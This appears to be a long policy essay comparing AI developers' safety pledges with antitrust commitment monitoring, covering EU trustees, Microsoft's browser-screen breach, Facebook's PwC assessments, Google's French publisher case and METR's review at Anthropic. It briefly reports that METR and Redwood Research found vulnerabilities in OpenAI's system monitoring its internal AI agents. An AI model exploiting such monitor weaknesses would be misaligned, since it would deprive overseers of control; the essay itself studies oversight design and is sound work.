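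| Promise | Who | What | When | Measure of success | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | Each signatory | Clear | Before the Paris summit in February 2025 | Publication, with little on how detailed the framework must be | The framework itself |
| Accord, 2026: monitor models' capabilities and alignment | Each signatory | Broad | During training and deployment | None | None specified |
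| December 2026: hire an external auditor | Each signatory | Clear | 31 December 2026 | None beyond the hiring | None specified |

The Seoul promise to publish was the easiest of the three to check, since anyone could look for the documents. It is harder to tell whether the documents bound the companies to anything. Stelling, Murray and colleagues tried to do so for SaferAI, a French non-profit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the whole process.

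Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The study concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

The standard behind those scores consists of two measurable conditions, one for the danger and one for the safeguard. For example, a hypothetical company might test whether its model can help novices with laboratory work related to biological weapons. It could promise that if novices using the model complete more than 30 per cent of the steps, its filters will block at least 99 per cent of dangerous requests in an attack by outside testers, and that it will pause if the filters fall short. An outsider with the test results could tell whether the company had kept that promise.

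The real frameworks are much looser. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as large as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which the Commission would probably reject because it requires commitments that do not depend on what a third party does.

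The companies can reasonably argue that nobody yet knows how to measure some of these dangers well. If a company commits to a precise threshold that turns out to be wrong, it must either break its promise or follow a bad rule. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be pragmatic.

Their results suggest that this defence excuses only part of the vagueness. A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had written down on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. It would score only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, where the science is hardest, but 75 per cent on governance, where the median was 20. Governance is where the typical framework fell furthest short of the best practice among its peers, even though a company needs no new science to write down who can stop a release.

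The scores involve judgment, record whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and describe documents rather than behaviour. A company with a poor framework may be careful in practice, but outsiders then have to take its word for it, which is the problem checkable wording is supposed to solve. Companies also have a newer reason to write loosely, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

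### A code that outsiders helped to write

The closest thing to a market test for AI promises was the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, and thirteen independent experts led it. Nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024.

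The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and produced the final code on 10 July 2025. Three rounds of comments is more than most competition commitments get, but each round was shorter than the one-month minimum for a market test. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, just under four weeks over Christmas for the second, and 19 days for the third.

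Parts of the resulting code are far easier to check than the accord. A signatory has two days to make an initial report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories are also expected to have outside evaluators test the riskiest models. A company may say it could not find a qualified evaluator only if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, which leaves a record.

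The process still fell well short of a market test, because outsiders commented on the rules for writing a safety framework but never on the frameworks themselves. Each company sends its framework to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary, or nothing at all. In an antitrust case, this would be like letting rivals comment on a guide to drafting commitments but giving them no chance to read the commitments Apple offered.

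The developers also had more access than other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model providers had been able to attend dedicated workshops with the drafters. Some of this access is hard to avoid, since the drafters needed to know what was technically possible, and the Commission also negotiates privately with a company before a market test. But the Commission then publishes the resulting text and waits for comments, whereas the drafters made their last changes to the code after the final round of comments had closed.

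Finally, companies could decline to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, although the AI Act still applies to both.

### Rewriting the auditor promise

The promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December is a good one to rewrite because it already specifies an actor, an act and a date. Duball described the accord's requirements for outside assessment as broad, and the new deadline does not narrow them. A company could keep the promise in full by signing a contract for a review of one minor control, with no completion date.

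Here is a version that an outsider could check. The later dates and the retention period are illustrative.

1. By 31 December 2026, the company will sign a contract with an external auditor and publish the auditor's name and the scope of the work.
2. By 31 January 2027, the company will publish its minimum standards for technical safety controls, with a pass mark for each control.
3. The auditor will test every control in those standards on the most capable model that the company is using, whether or not the company has released it.
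4. By 30 June 2027, the auditor will finish a report that gives a separate pass or fail for each control.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company will publish it. The company may remove passages that would help an attacker, but must mark each removal and give the reason.
6. The company will keep the test records, and its correspondence with the auditor, for five years.

Publishing the auditor's name and the audit's scope stops a company from announcing an unnamed auditor or hiring one to look at very little. It also lets others ask whether the auditor is independent, a term that needs its own definition. The pass marks have to be fixed before the audit so that the company cannot adjust them after seeing the results.

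The third item prevents a company from sending the auditor only the controls that work well, or an older and safer model. The choice of model matters because several of this year's incidents happened during testing, so an audit limited to products on sale could miss the models that caused them.

A completion date fills the gap that Stan noticed, since without one an audit can remain "under way" indefinitely. Reporting the result for each control separately prevents an overall verdict such as "broadly satisfactory" from hiding a failure. Publication stops the company from withholding a bad report, and marking removals makes it harder to use security as a pretext for cutting embarrassing findings. The records allow a second auditor to repeat the work, and the correspondence would show whether the company had pressed the first auditor to soften a draft.

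Companies would object to some of this. Pass marks could show attackers where the defences are weakest, so the second item may need the same security exception as the fifth. An audit of an unreleased model also exposes commercial secrets, although a confidentiality agreement can largely protect them.

A more serious weakness is that each company would still write its own standards, so it could set low pass marks, meet them all and publish an excellent report. A more precise auditor clause cannot fix that, but a market test of the standards could help. If the companies published their drafts by the end of December, security researchers, customers and rival developers would have a month to point out pass marks that were too low before the 31 January deadline.

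## Who monitors a commitment, and what access they need

Outsiders can check some promises, such as Microsoft's promise on the price of its office software. But they can't see which Google engineers use data from the Chrome browser, or watch an AI company test an unreleased model. Someone with access inside the company has to check promises about such work, and a competition authority rarely has the staff or technical skill to do that for every company that has made it a promise.

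In the EU, a monitoring trustee often checks whether a company is keeping its commitments. Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* summarises a 2025 study for the European Commission, which counted 51 commitment decisions up to the end of 2022. Six were structural, seven combined behavioural promises with structural elements such as handing over airport slots, and 38 were purely behavioural. Companies appointed trustees in all the structural cases, the vast majority of the mixed ones and about half of the behavioural ones.

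This seems backwards at first, since a sale happens once and everyone can see it, whereas a promise about behaviour may need watching for ten years. It is probably partly because a business can lose staff and customers while it waits for a buyer, so somebody has to protect it until the sale. The company's customers and rivals can also monitor many behavioural promises, but AI pledges mostly lack such monitors.

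### The trustee's mandate

The mandate is a contract between the company and the trustee, on terms the Commission approves. The Commission publishes templates for mergers, and the European Union's *Co-operative Antitrust in Remedy Design* (2025) notes that merging companies can use the commitments template even when they are not selling anything. Antitrust commitments usually borrow the templates' trustee provisions. Details vary by case, but the standard terms give the company less control than one might expect, given that it hires the trustee.

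The company proposes one or more candidates for trustee, with the full terms of the mandate and an outline of the work. The Commission can reject any of them. If it approves several, the company chooses. If it rejects them all, the company must propose more. If the Commission rejects those too, it picks a trustee whom the company must appoint, so a company can't escape monitoring by proposing only friendly candidates.

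The company also pays the trustee. The template requires that the payment not impede the trustee's independence, which would rule out a bonus for a favourable report. The trustee must be independent of the company at the start and stay free of conflicts of interest. Under the model mandate, the trustee's team may not do other work for the company during the mandate or for a year afterwards unless the Commission agrees. Trustees are often accountancy or consulting firms, and a large company may be worth more to them as an ordinary client than as the subject of a mandate. The one-year rule delays that ordinary work but does not prevent it. A firm that wants more trustee work also has reason to please both the companies that propose trustees and the Commission, which approves them.

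The trustee gets access to the company's books, records, managers, other staff, sites and technical information, as far as the job requires. A trustee who is an accountant may not be able to read source code, so trustees can hire expert advisers at the company's expense. The company can't unreasonably refuse to approve these advisers, and if it does refuse, the Commission can approve them instead.

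The trustee reports to the Commission at fixed intervals, and promptly if it has reasonable grounds to think the company is breaking a commitment. It sends the company a non-confidential copy at the same time. The trustee takes instructions from the Commission, not the company. It may suggest improvements to the company, but only the Commission can punish a breach.

The company can't sack a trustee because it dislikes their reports. It needs a good reason, such as a conflict of interest, and the Commission's prior approval. The Commission can also demand a replacement and keep the old trustee in place until the new one has taken over the files.

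Monitoring depends on the company's cooperation, and Google did not cooperate with its monitoring trustee in a French case about payments to news publishers. But the trustee can at least report a refusal to an authority that can act on it.

### Why the Commission can't impose a trustee

The Commission once tried to force a trustee on a company that had not offered one. In March 2004 it found that Microsoft had abused its dominance in PC operating systems and fined it €497 million. It also ordered Microsoft, among other things, to give rivals the technical information their server software needed to work smoothly with Windows. A competition official can't easily tell whether thousands of pages of such information are complete, so the Commission told Microsoft to propose a monitoring trustee. Microsoft would pay the trustee and provide access to its staff, documents, premises and source code.

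In October 2005 the Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist, from Microsoft's list of candidates. He soon concluded that programmers could not develop a product from the documentation Microsoft had supplied.

Microsoft had meanwhile challenged the decision in what is now the EU's General Court. In September 2007 it lost on almost everything except the trustee. The Court accepted that the Commission may ask an outside expert for advice, but held that the Commission could not legally delegate its investigative powers to an independent person, as it had done here with no time limit. The Court also found no legal basis for making Microsoft pay for the trustee, because checking whether a company obeys a decision is the Commission's responsibility. In 2009 the Commission replaced the trustee with technical consultants it could call on when needed.

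Commitment decisions avoid both problems because the company itself offers to give a trustee access and to pay for the trustee's work. The Commission then makes that offer binding along with the company's other commitments. This fits the reasoning in *Alrosa*, where the Court of Justice held that a company may knowingly promise more than the Commission could order.

As a result, the Commission can watch a company it has never found guilty more closely than one it has found guilty. According to Wolters Kluwer, no company has had a trustee after a prohibition decision since the Microsoft case, and the study lists this as one reason prohibition decisions work imperfectly. The Commission can still hire experts at public expense, as it did to check how Google treated rival shopping services, but they have to work within the Commission's ordinary powers.

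An AI company is in a similar position wherever no statute gives evaluators a right of entry. Evaluators then see only what the company has agreed to show them, so the best time to settle the terms of access is before the company signs the pledge, while it still wants something in return.

### Privacy Sandbox: inspecting software before its release

The antitrust case that most resembles the monitoring of an unreleased AI model concerned Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. These small files let advertisers follow people from one website to another. Google would replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools for targeting and measuring advertising without tracking individuals in the same way. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021 because it worried that rival advertising companies would lose data they depended on,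 while Google would still have plenty of its own.

Google offered commitments and improved them after two consultations, and the CMA made them binding in February 2022. Google promised to develop the tools under the CMA's supervision and not to design them to favour its own advertising business. It also promised to limit its use of personal data, including people's Chrome browsing histories, for advertising once the cookies had gone. It would wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies so that the CMA could deal with any remaining concerns.

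These promises were hard to monitor because the software was unfinished, its design kept changing, and the evidence about data use was inside Google's systems. In 2022 the CMA approved ING, a Dutch bank, as monitoring trustee, and S-RM, a security consultancy, served as technical expert. ING looked at how Google made and recorded its decisions, and S-RM helped ING examine the internal controls on data. This division of labour makes sense because it takes technical expertise to find out whether a company's systems would stop its advertising engineers from using data that a policy tells them to leave alone.

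Besides the trustee and the expert, the CMA examined the designs itself, together with the UK's data protection regulator. Google published quarterly progress reports, and advertisers and publishers sent in complaints. In January 2024 the CMA reported that Google had complied with its commitments so far, but it also listed dozens of unresolved concerns about the tools. Google was following the promised process, but that process had not yet produced a design the CMA would accept. An AI auditor could similarly find that a company had run every test it promised and that the model was still unsafe to release.

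In July 2024 Google abandoned the plan, saying it would keep third-party cookies and ask users to make a choice about them. In April 2025 it dropped the new prompt as well. In June 2025 the CMA consulted on ending the commitments, and on 17 October it released Google from them because Google no longer intended to make the change that had caused the concern. The same day, Google announced that it would retire most of the Privacy Sandbox tools.

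The monitors therefore never had to do what would have been their hardest task, checking how Google used data after the cookies disappeared. We can't tell whether they would have caught a violation. But for more than three years, Google let outsiders examine its unfinished software and internal data controls on behalf of a regulator, at its own expense. That weakens the argument that such work is too sensitive for outsiders to see, although leaked model weights would do far more damage than leaked plans for an advertising tool.

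### Facebook: assessors who tested the wrong thing

Facebook also paid for an outside check, with much worse results. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a consent order settling charges that Facebook had repeatedly broken its privacy promises to users. Facebook agreed to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, and an FTC official had to approve the choice. Formally, this was close to how the European Commission appoints a trustee.

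The order required PwC, the assessor, to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited the company, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. The problem was that PwC did not have to investigate whether Facebook was keeping every promise it had made to its users. Facebook's management described the controls and asserted that they were effective, and PwC examined whether the evidence supported that assertion. Much of that evidence came from Facebook's own staff and documents.

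A company can pass such an assessment while something goes badly wrong outside the listed controls. In 2014, a researcher's personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who took it and about their friends, most of whom had never heard of it. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015 and later estimated that it might have affected up to 87 million people. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 still concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively. Most of the public heard about the problem from journalists in March 2018.

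The reporting requirements were also weak. Facebook had to send its first assessment to the FTC, but it could keep later ones on file unless the FTC asked for them.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. According to the FTC, Facebook had let apps collect data about users' friends while misleading users about how to prevent it, and had failed to vet app developers properly. Other charges concerned facial recognition and the use in advertising of phone numbers people had provided for security.

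The settlement required the assessor to gather facts independently, take samples and run tests, rather than rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook also had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. Facebook's owner, by then called Meta, contested the FTC's case. Scrutiny of the company had also increased after the scandal, so the new terms cannot fully explain the assessor's findings. But Facebook was still paying the assessor, which suggests that payment alone did not explain the earlier failure to report problems.

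### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI, conducted the most thorough outside review of an AI company so far. In September 2026 Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

METR's staff had already started work by then. From 12 August to 29 October, they examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on computing power, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They also learned when each model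 had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, which outsiders normally never see. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, and that it neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

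METR published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't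 discuss.

That right proved useful when METR reviewed the company's risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version, from August, that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

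Someone with access to only the public version could not have made that correction. METR made its own estimate from the underlying figures, whereas PwC's task at Facebook was to decide whether management's assertion was accurate.

### How independent is METR?

In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR checked Anthropic too little to matter, if at all. SE Gyges thought METR had too few staff and was too close to the people it was checking. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and added that Anthropic could take away whatever authority METR had over it.

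The case against METR is weakest on funding. METR says it is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free model use, which Anthropic also supplied for this assessment. METR is still more financially independent than an EU trustee, whom the monitored company pays directly.

Personal ties are harder to dismiss. One member of the assessment team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The EU's model mandate bars monitors from paid work for the company for a year after their monitoring ends. A similar rule on employment would help here, though it would be a burden because few people can do this work.

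METR's published judgments count in its favour. In May it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. An evaluator who only wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic is unlikely to have published that review or the November one. Still, METR acknowledges the pressure to stay on good terms, and notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

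The objection about authority is the strongest. When Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, METR could only report it, whereas a trustee could go to the Commission. METR has run into a similar limit at OpenAI. It and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. A good mandate would require the monitor to verify such fixes.

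Anthropic has since widened the access. It announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.

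Placing more reviewers inside the company won't solve the problem of redaction. Companies can reasonably keep secrets from competitors, and the public doesn't see everything an EU trustee finds either, but the Commission does. If METR could send its full report to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an official could check whether the evidence supported the published conclusion, and Anthropic could still keep its secrets from rivals.

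### The accord's auditors

The other five signatories of the September 2026 accord also have to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Compared with the monitors described so far, and with Meta's Oversight Board, the auditors start from a weak position:

| Monitor | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who reads the report first | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU monitoring trustee | The company, with the Commission's approval | The company | The Commission; the company gets a non-confidential copy at the same time | The Commission, which can fine the company |
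| Facebook's assessor under the 2012 order | Facebook, with the FTC's approval | Facebook | Facebook | The FTC, through the courts |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | Anthropic, which can redact it | Anthropic |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | The company, unless it finds an evaluator that works for free | The company and its board committee | The company |
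| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped to choose the other early members | Meta, through a trust | The Board, which publishes its decisions | Meta, which has promised to follow rulings on individual posts |

Every entry in the auditors' row depends on the company. The White House task force could ask to see the auditors' reports, but neither the accord nor the December deadlines require a company to provide them.

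Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC also gave it internal compliance staff, an outside assessor and an independent board committee, which correspond to three of the accord's four layers. Unlike the accord, the settlement is backed by the FTC, which can go to court to enforce it.

The auditors' question is also worryingly close to the one PwC answered in 2017. They will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "operate as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working as designed. To avoid this, the contract should let the auditor look for dangers that the listed controls miss. Like the 2019 settlement, it should also forbid the auditor to rely mainly on management's word.

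Two days after the signing, the Oversight Board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to the people building AI. The Board has first-hand experience of overseeing a company, because Meta created it to review the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Kenji Yoshino, a Board member, describes part of a good design in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. An overseer should publish its decisions and how it reached them, and the public should be able to see how the company responds. Published decisions also set precedents that others can criticise.

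METR's reports come fairly close to that standard, apart from the redactions, and Anthropic has said that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. But the accord doesn't require the other signatories to publish their auditors' findings.

The Board has its own weakness, because only Meta contributes to the trust that funds it. An article in Just Security argues that this has not compromised the Board's independence but makes its future less secure, and proposes a fund that the whole industry would pay into. Such a fund could also help with AI audits. If an outside body paid auditors and assigned them to companies, auditors would have no client to please, and companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor.

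Evaluators have also made demands. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares several open letters, including one from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems. More than 200 people signed that letter in September, calling for the conditions for credible evaluation to become increasingly standardised, codified and enforced. Researchers at two American think tanks wrote another, with 141 signatories, calling for shared standards so that results would be comparable across countries. Few people signed more than one of the letters, which Pielemeier sees as a sign of poor coordination. The companies will therefore face no single set of demands when they negotiate with their auditors this month.

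They could still copy parts of the trustee's mandate without waiting for a law, or for the independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028. A contract could require the auditor to send its full report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on the day the company receives it, and to tell the Center about any refusal of access. It could also bar the company from dismissing the auditor without telling the Center why. The Center would have no new power to punish anyone, but a company would find it much harder to hide a bad report.

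## Broken commitments: how they were found and punished

A commitment decision lets the Commission fine a company that breaks its commitments, but someone must first notice the breach. Microsoft, the first company to pay such a fine, broke a simple public promise for 14 months and during that time told the Commission that it was complying. In a later French case, a trustee found problems within six months, although Google made the trustee's work unnecessarily difficult.

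### Microsoft's missing browser screen

In December 2007 Opera, a Norwegian browser company, complained to the Commission that Microsoft tied Internet Explorer to Windows. Microsoft had about 90 per cent of the PC operating system market, so nearly every new PC came with Internet Explorer, and rival browsers had no equally good way to reach users. The Commission sent Microsoft formal charges in January 2009. Microsoft offered commitments that October and amended them after a market test. On 16 December 2009 the Commission made them binding for five years.

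Microsoft's main promise was to show a "choice screen" offering up to 12 browsers to Windows users in Europe who had Internet Explorer as their default (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009 relating to a proceeding under Article 102*, 2009). The five most widely used browsers would appear first, in a new random order each time so that Microsoft could not put its own at the front. The screen reached users from March 2010, and by November they had downloaded 84 million browsers through it (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2013).

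Microsoft monitored itself, and the commitments did not provide for a trustee. It had to report to the Commission after six months and then every December on any difficulties, complaints from third parties and how many people used the screen. Out-Law News' *Regulator will be 'stricter' in monitoring commitments made to resolve competition concerns* quotes Commissioner Almunia's 2013 explanation that the Commission had left the monitoring to Microsoft "because the commitment was straightforward".

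In February 2011 Microsoft released Service Pack 1, a large package of updates for Windows 7. Its engineers had electronic reminders to add the choice screen to the new version but left it out, according to Hinds and Eaton's *Commitment issues*. About 15.3 million people did not see the screen between 17 May 2011 and 16 July 2012. In December 2011 Microsoft still reported to the Commission that it was complying. "We trusted the reports about the compliance," Almunia said afterwards, according to InvestSMART's *$713m fine as Microsoft caught with its browsers up* (2013).

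A third party complained to the Commission in June 2012. Rival companies reported the problem, according to Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2013) and InvestSMART. Microsoft admitted the failure in July and warned that up to 28 million PCs might lack the browser choice screen, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Pays Hefty Fine for Violating EU Browser Choice*. It offered the screen to affected users by the end of that month.

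Rivals had an interest in the screen, yet they took about 13 months to report that it was gone. Perhaps they were slow because the screen was missing from only one version of Windows, and people kept downloading the rivals' browsers through it on the others. Users who never saw the screen had no reason to know that Microsoft owed them one. A Commission official or any other outsider could have found the problem by setting up one new PC with Service Pack 1, but none of them had the job of checking.

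### An honest mistake that cost €561 million

The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million on 6 March 2013. Almunia said there was no sign that the company had broken its promise deliberately, but the Commission can fine companies for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones. Microsoft had little basis for blaming the wording, because it had written to the Commission in July 2012 that there was "no ambiguity in the relevant Commitment language" and that all the relevant people at the company had fully understood it.

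The Commission treats any failure to keep a commitment as serious, because it accepts commitments instead of finishing a case. It thought a company with Microsoft's resources should have had better procedures. Microsoft had also already incurred more than €1.1 billion in penalty payments for failing to comply with the 2004 order on server information.

Microsoft's cooperation lowered the fine. The company had readily admitted the breach, investigated the causes and given the Commission useful information. But the Commission gave Microsoft no credit for restoring the screen quickly, which it was obliged to do anyway. It also gave none for the company's new internal checks or for the fact that nobody had paid such a fine before.

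Almunia conceded that the Commission had been "naive" to let Microsoft monitor itself. He said it would use trustees more often, define their duties more precisely and pay closer attention to their reports. Alan Davis, a competition lawyer at the firm that publishes Out-Law News, had been surprised that the Commission did not require a trustee from the start. The Commission cannot impose a trustee, so it would have had to refuse Microsoft's offer until the company included one.

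A full-time trustee might have been excessive for a promise this simple, but an independent tester could easily have checked each new version of Windows before Microsoft released it. AI companies face a similar risk whenever they replace a model, because a safeguard that worked on the old model may be missing from the new one. A company's yearly report could repeat last year's assurance without anyone checking that it was still true, so an auditor should test the new model directly.

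### Google and the French publishers

A French law of July 2019 gave press publishers and news agencies a right to payment when online services display their content. Google's response led to a dispute with publishers. More than four years into it, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Google €250 million in its *Decision 24-D-03 of 15 March 2024* (2024).

In April 2020 the authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith. In July 2021 it fined the company €500 million for disobeying that order, and threatened a further €300,000 for each day of delay. Google offered commitments that December, six days after receiving the authority's preliminary assessment. It revised them repeatedly before the authority accepted them in June 2022, and they became binding on 27 July.

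There were seven numbered commitments and a separate duty to cooperate with a trustee. The authority found that Google had broken four of the seven, as well as the duty to cooperate:

| Commitment | What Google had promised | What the authority found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To negotiate payment in good faith, using transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria | Publishers could not follow how Google calculated its offers, and the calculations left out revenue that should have counted |
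| 2 | To give publishers the information they needed to assess an offer | Some data were incomplete or unreliable, and some publishers received no separate figures for parts of their sites |
| 4 | To make an offer that met the conditions of Commitment 1 within three months | The offers arrived on time but did not meet those conditions |
| 6 | To keep the negotiations separate from its other business with publishers | Publishers could not keep their articles out of Google's AI service without also leaving its search engine |
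| Cooperation | To cooperate fully with the trustee | Google paid late, withheld information and tried to change how the trustee reported its concerns |

In the first of these breaches, Google made its offer on time but left publishers unable to negotiate. It estimated a total sum for all eligible publishers and divided it according to how much traffic each site received from search engines. Google would give a publisher its own site's traffic figure on request but withheld the total traffic for all the sites, so the publisher could not work out whether its share was right.

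Google also put a low value on the indirect benefits of news. Someone who comes to Google to read about an election may stay to search for a hotel, and Google earns money from the hotel advertisement. In Google's own data, visits that included its news services brought in over 50 per cent more revenue on average than other visits. Yet the lump sum it offered publishers for indirect benefits was less than 1 per cent of its French search advertising revenue. Google paid nothing for headlines displayed on their own, which made up 20 to 30 per cent of what Google News showed in September 2022.

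In March 2023, after the trustee had found that Google's offers were not "transparent", "objective" and "non-discriminatory", Google asked it what those words meant. Google had proposed them 15 months earlier. The French authority replied that a company has to understand a promise before making it. Vague words helped Google less than they would help an AI company that breaks a pledge, because the authority had the power to decide what they meant. Under the September 2026 accord, each signatory is largely free to interpret its own promises.

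Google settled in December 2023. It agreed not to contest the breaches, without admitting guilt, and the authority set the fine within a range the two sides had agreed. Google also promised to improve its offers, for instance by offering at least as much for indirect revenue as for direct revenue from search. The settlement saved time, but it meant Google never fully argued its side and no court tested the authority's reasoning.

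### How Google treated its trustee

The advisory firm Accuracy became the trustee in October 2022. It reported to the authority monthly and quarterly, and in its first quarterly report, in January 2023, it found that Google's offers were not transparent enough. The authority opened its own investigation on 20 July 2023, about two weeks after the third quarterly report. The trustee gave its first warning in less than half the time it took anyone to report Microsoft's missing screen, although Google's breaches were much harder to see.

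The trustee managed this despite several difficulties, including late payment. Its contract required Google to pay invoices on receipt, and Google could easily afford the fees, but it took 43 days on average to pay. Payment could come as many as 136 days after the month in which the trustee did the work. A smaller monitor that had to wait that long might hesitate to take on extra work. If a company pays its own auditor, the contract could require payment in advance.

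On 16 November 2022 Google launched an automated system to receive publishers' requests, send them offers and conclude contracts. Publishers would deal with Google mainly through this system, so its design affected most of what the trustee had to monitor. The trustee learned of the system by chance during a monthly call on 5 December, too late to check it before publishers started using it. It asked Google for advance notice of such changes. The authority treated Google's failure to tell the trustee about the launch as a breach of the duty to cooperate.

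After the trustee's first quarterly report, Google also complained that the trustee should have raised its concerns with the company before telling the authority. It pressed the point from March until at least June 2023, and suggested how the trustee should word a concern. Google cited a clause that it read as requiring the trustee to discuss possible breaches with it. The authority concluded that Google was trying to gain time to change its behaviour before investigators found out.

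An early warning lets a company correct an honest mistake sooner. But if the company always hears first, it can fix whatever the monitor finds, and the authority never learns how often the company breaks its commitments. The EU's standard mandate avoids this by having the trustee report to the company and the authority at the same time. Under the accord, the company will normally hear first, which is what Google sought.

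### When a missing answer counts as a breach

Commitment 3 required Google to keep displaying publishers' content in the same way during negotiations. Commitment 5 barred the negotiations from affecting where that content appeared in Google's results. At first the trustee could not check either commitment, because Google had no specific procedure for showing that it complied. Until April 2023, Google only referred the trustee to its internal rules and to "safeguards" against unauthorised changes. The trustee did not have enough evidence on Commitment 6, which required Google to keep the negotiations separate, until October.

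A company could benefit from this kind of vagueness if the authority had to prove every breach from the company's own records. Paragraph 300 of the French decision addresses this by requiring Google to give the trustee tangible evidence from the day the commitments take effect. If the trustee can't verify a commitment because of what Google has supplied or failed to supply, the authority treats that as non-compliance.

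The rule puts the burden on the party that has the records. French courts already expect a company to make sure from the outset that it can carry out any commitment it offers. But the rule had a milder effect in this case than its wording suggests. The authority used the missing evidence to show that Google had failed to cooperate with the trustee, and did not find that Google had broken Commitments 3 or 5.

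The trustee concluded that Google had complied with Commitment 4 because the offers arrived on time, and by October 2023 it was also satisfied about Commitment 6. The authority overruled it on both. Someone other than the monitor therefore needs to be able to read the evidence and reach a different conclusion.

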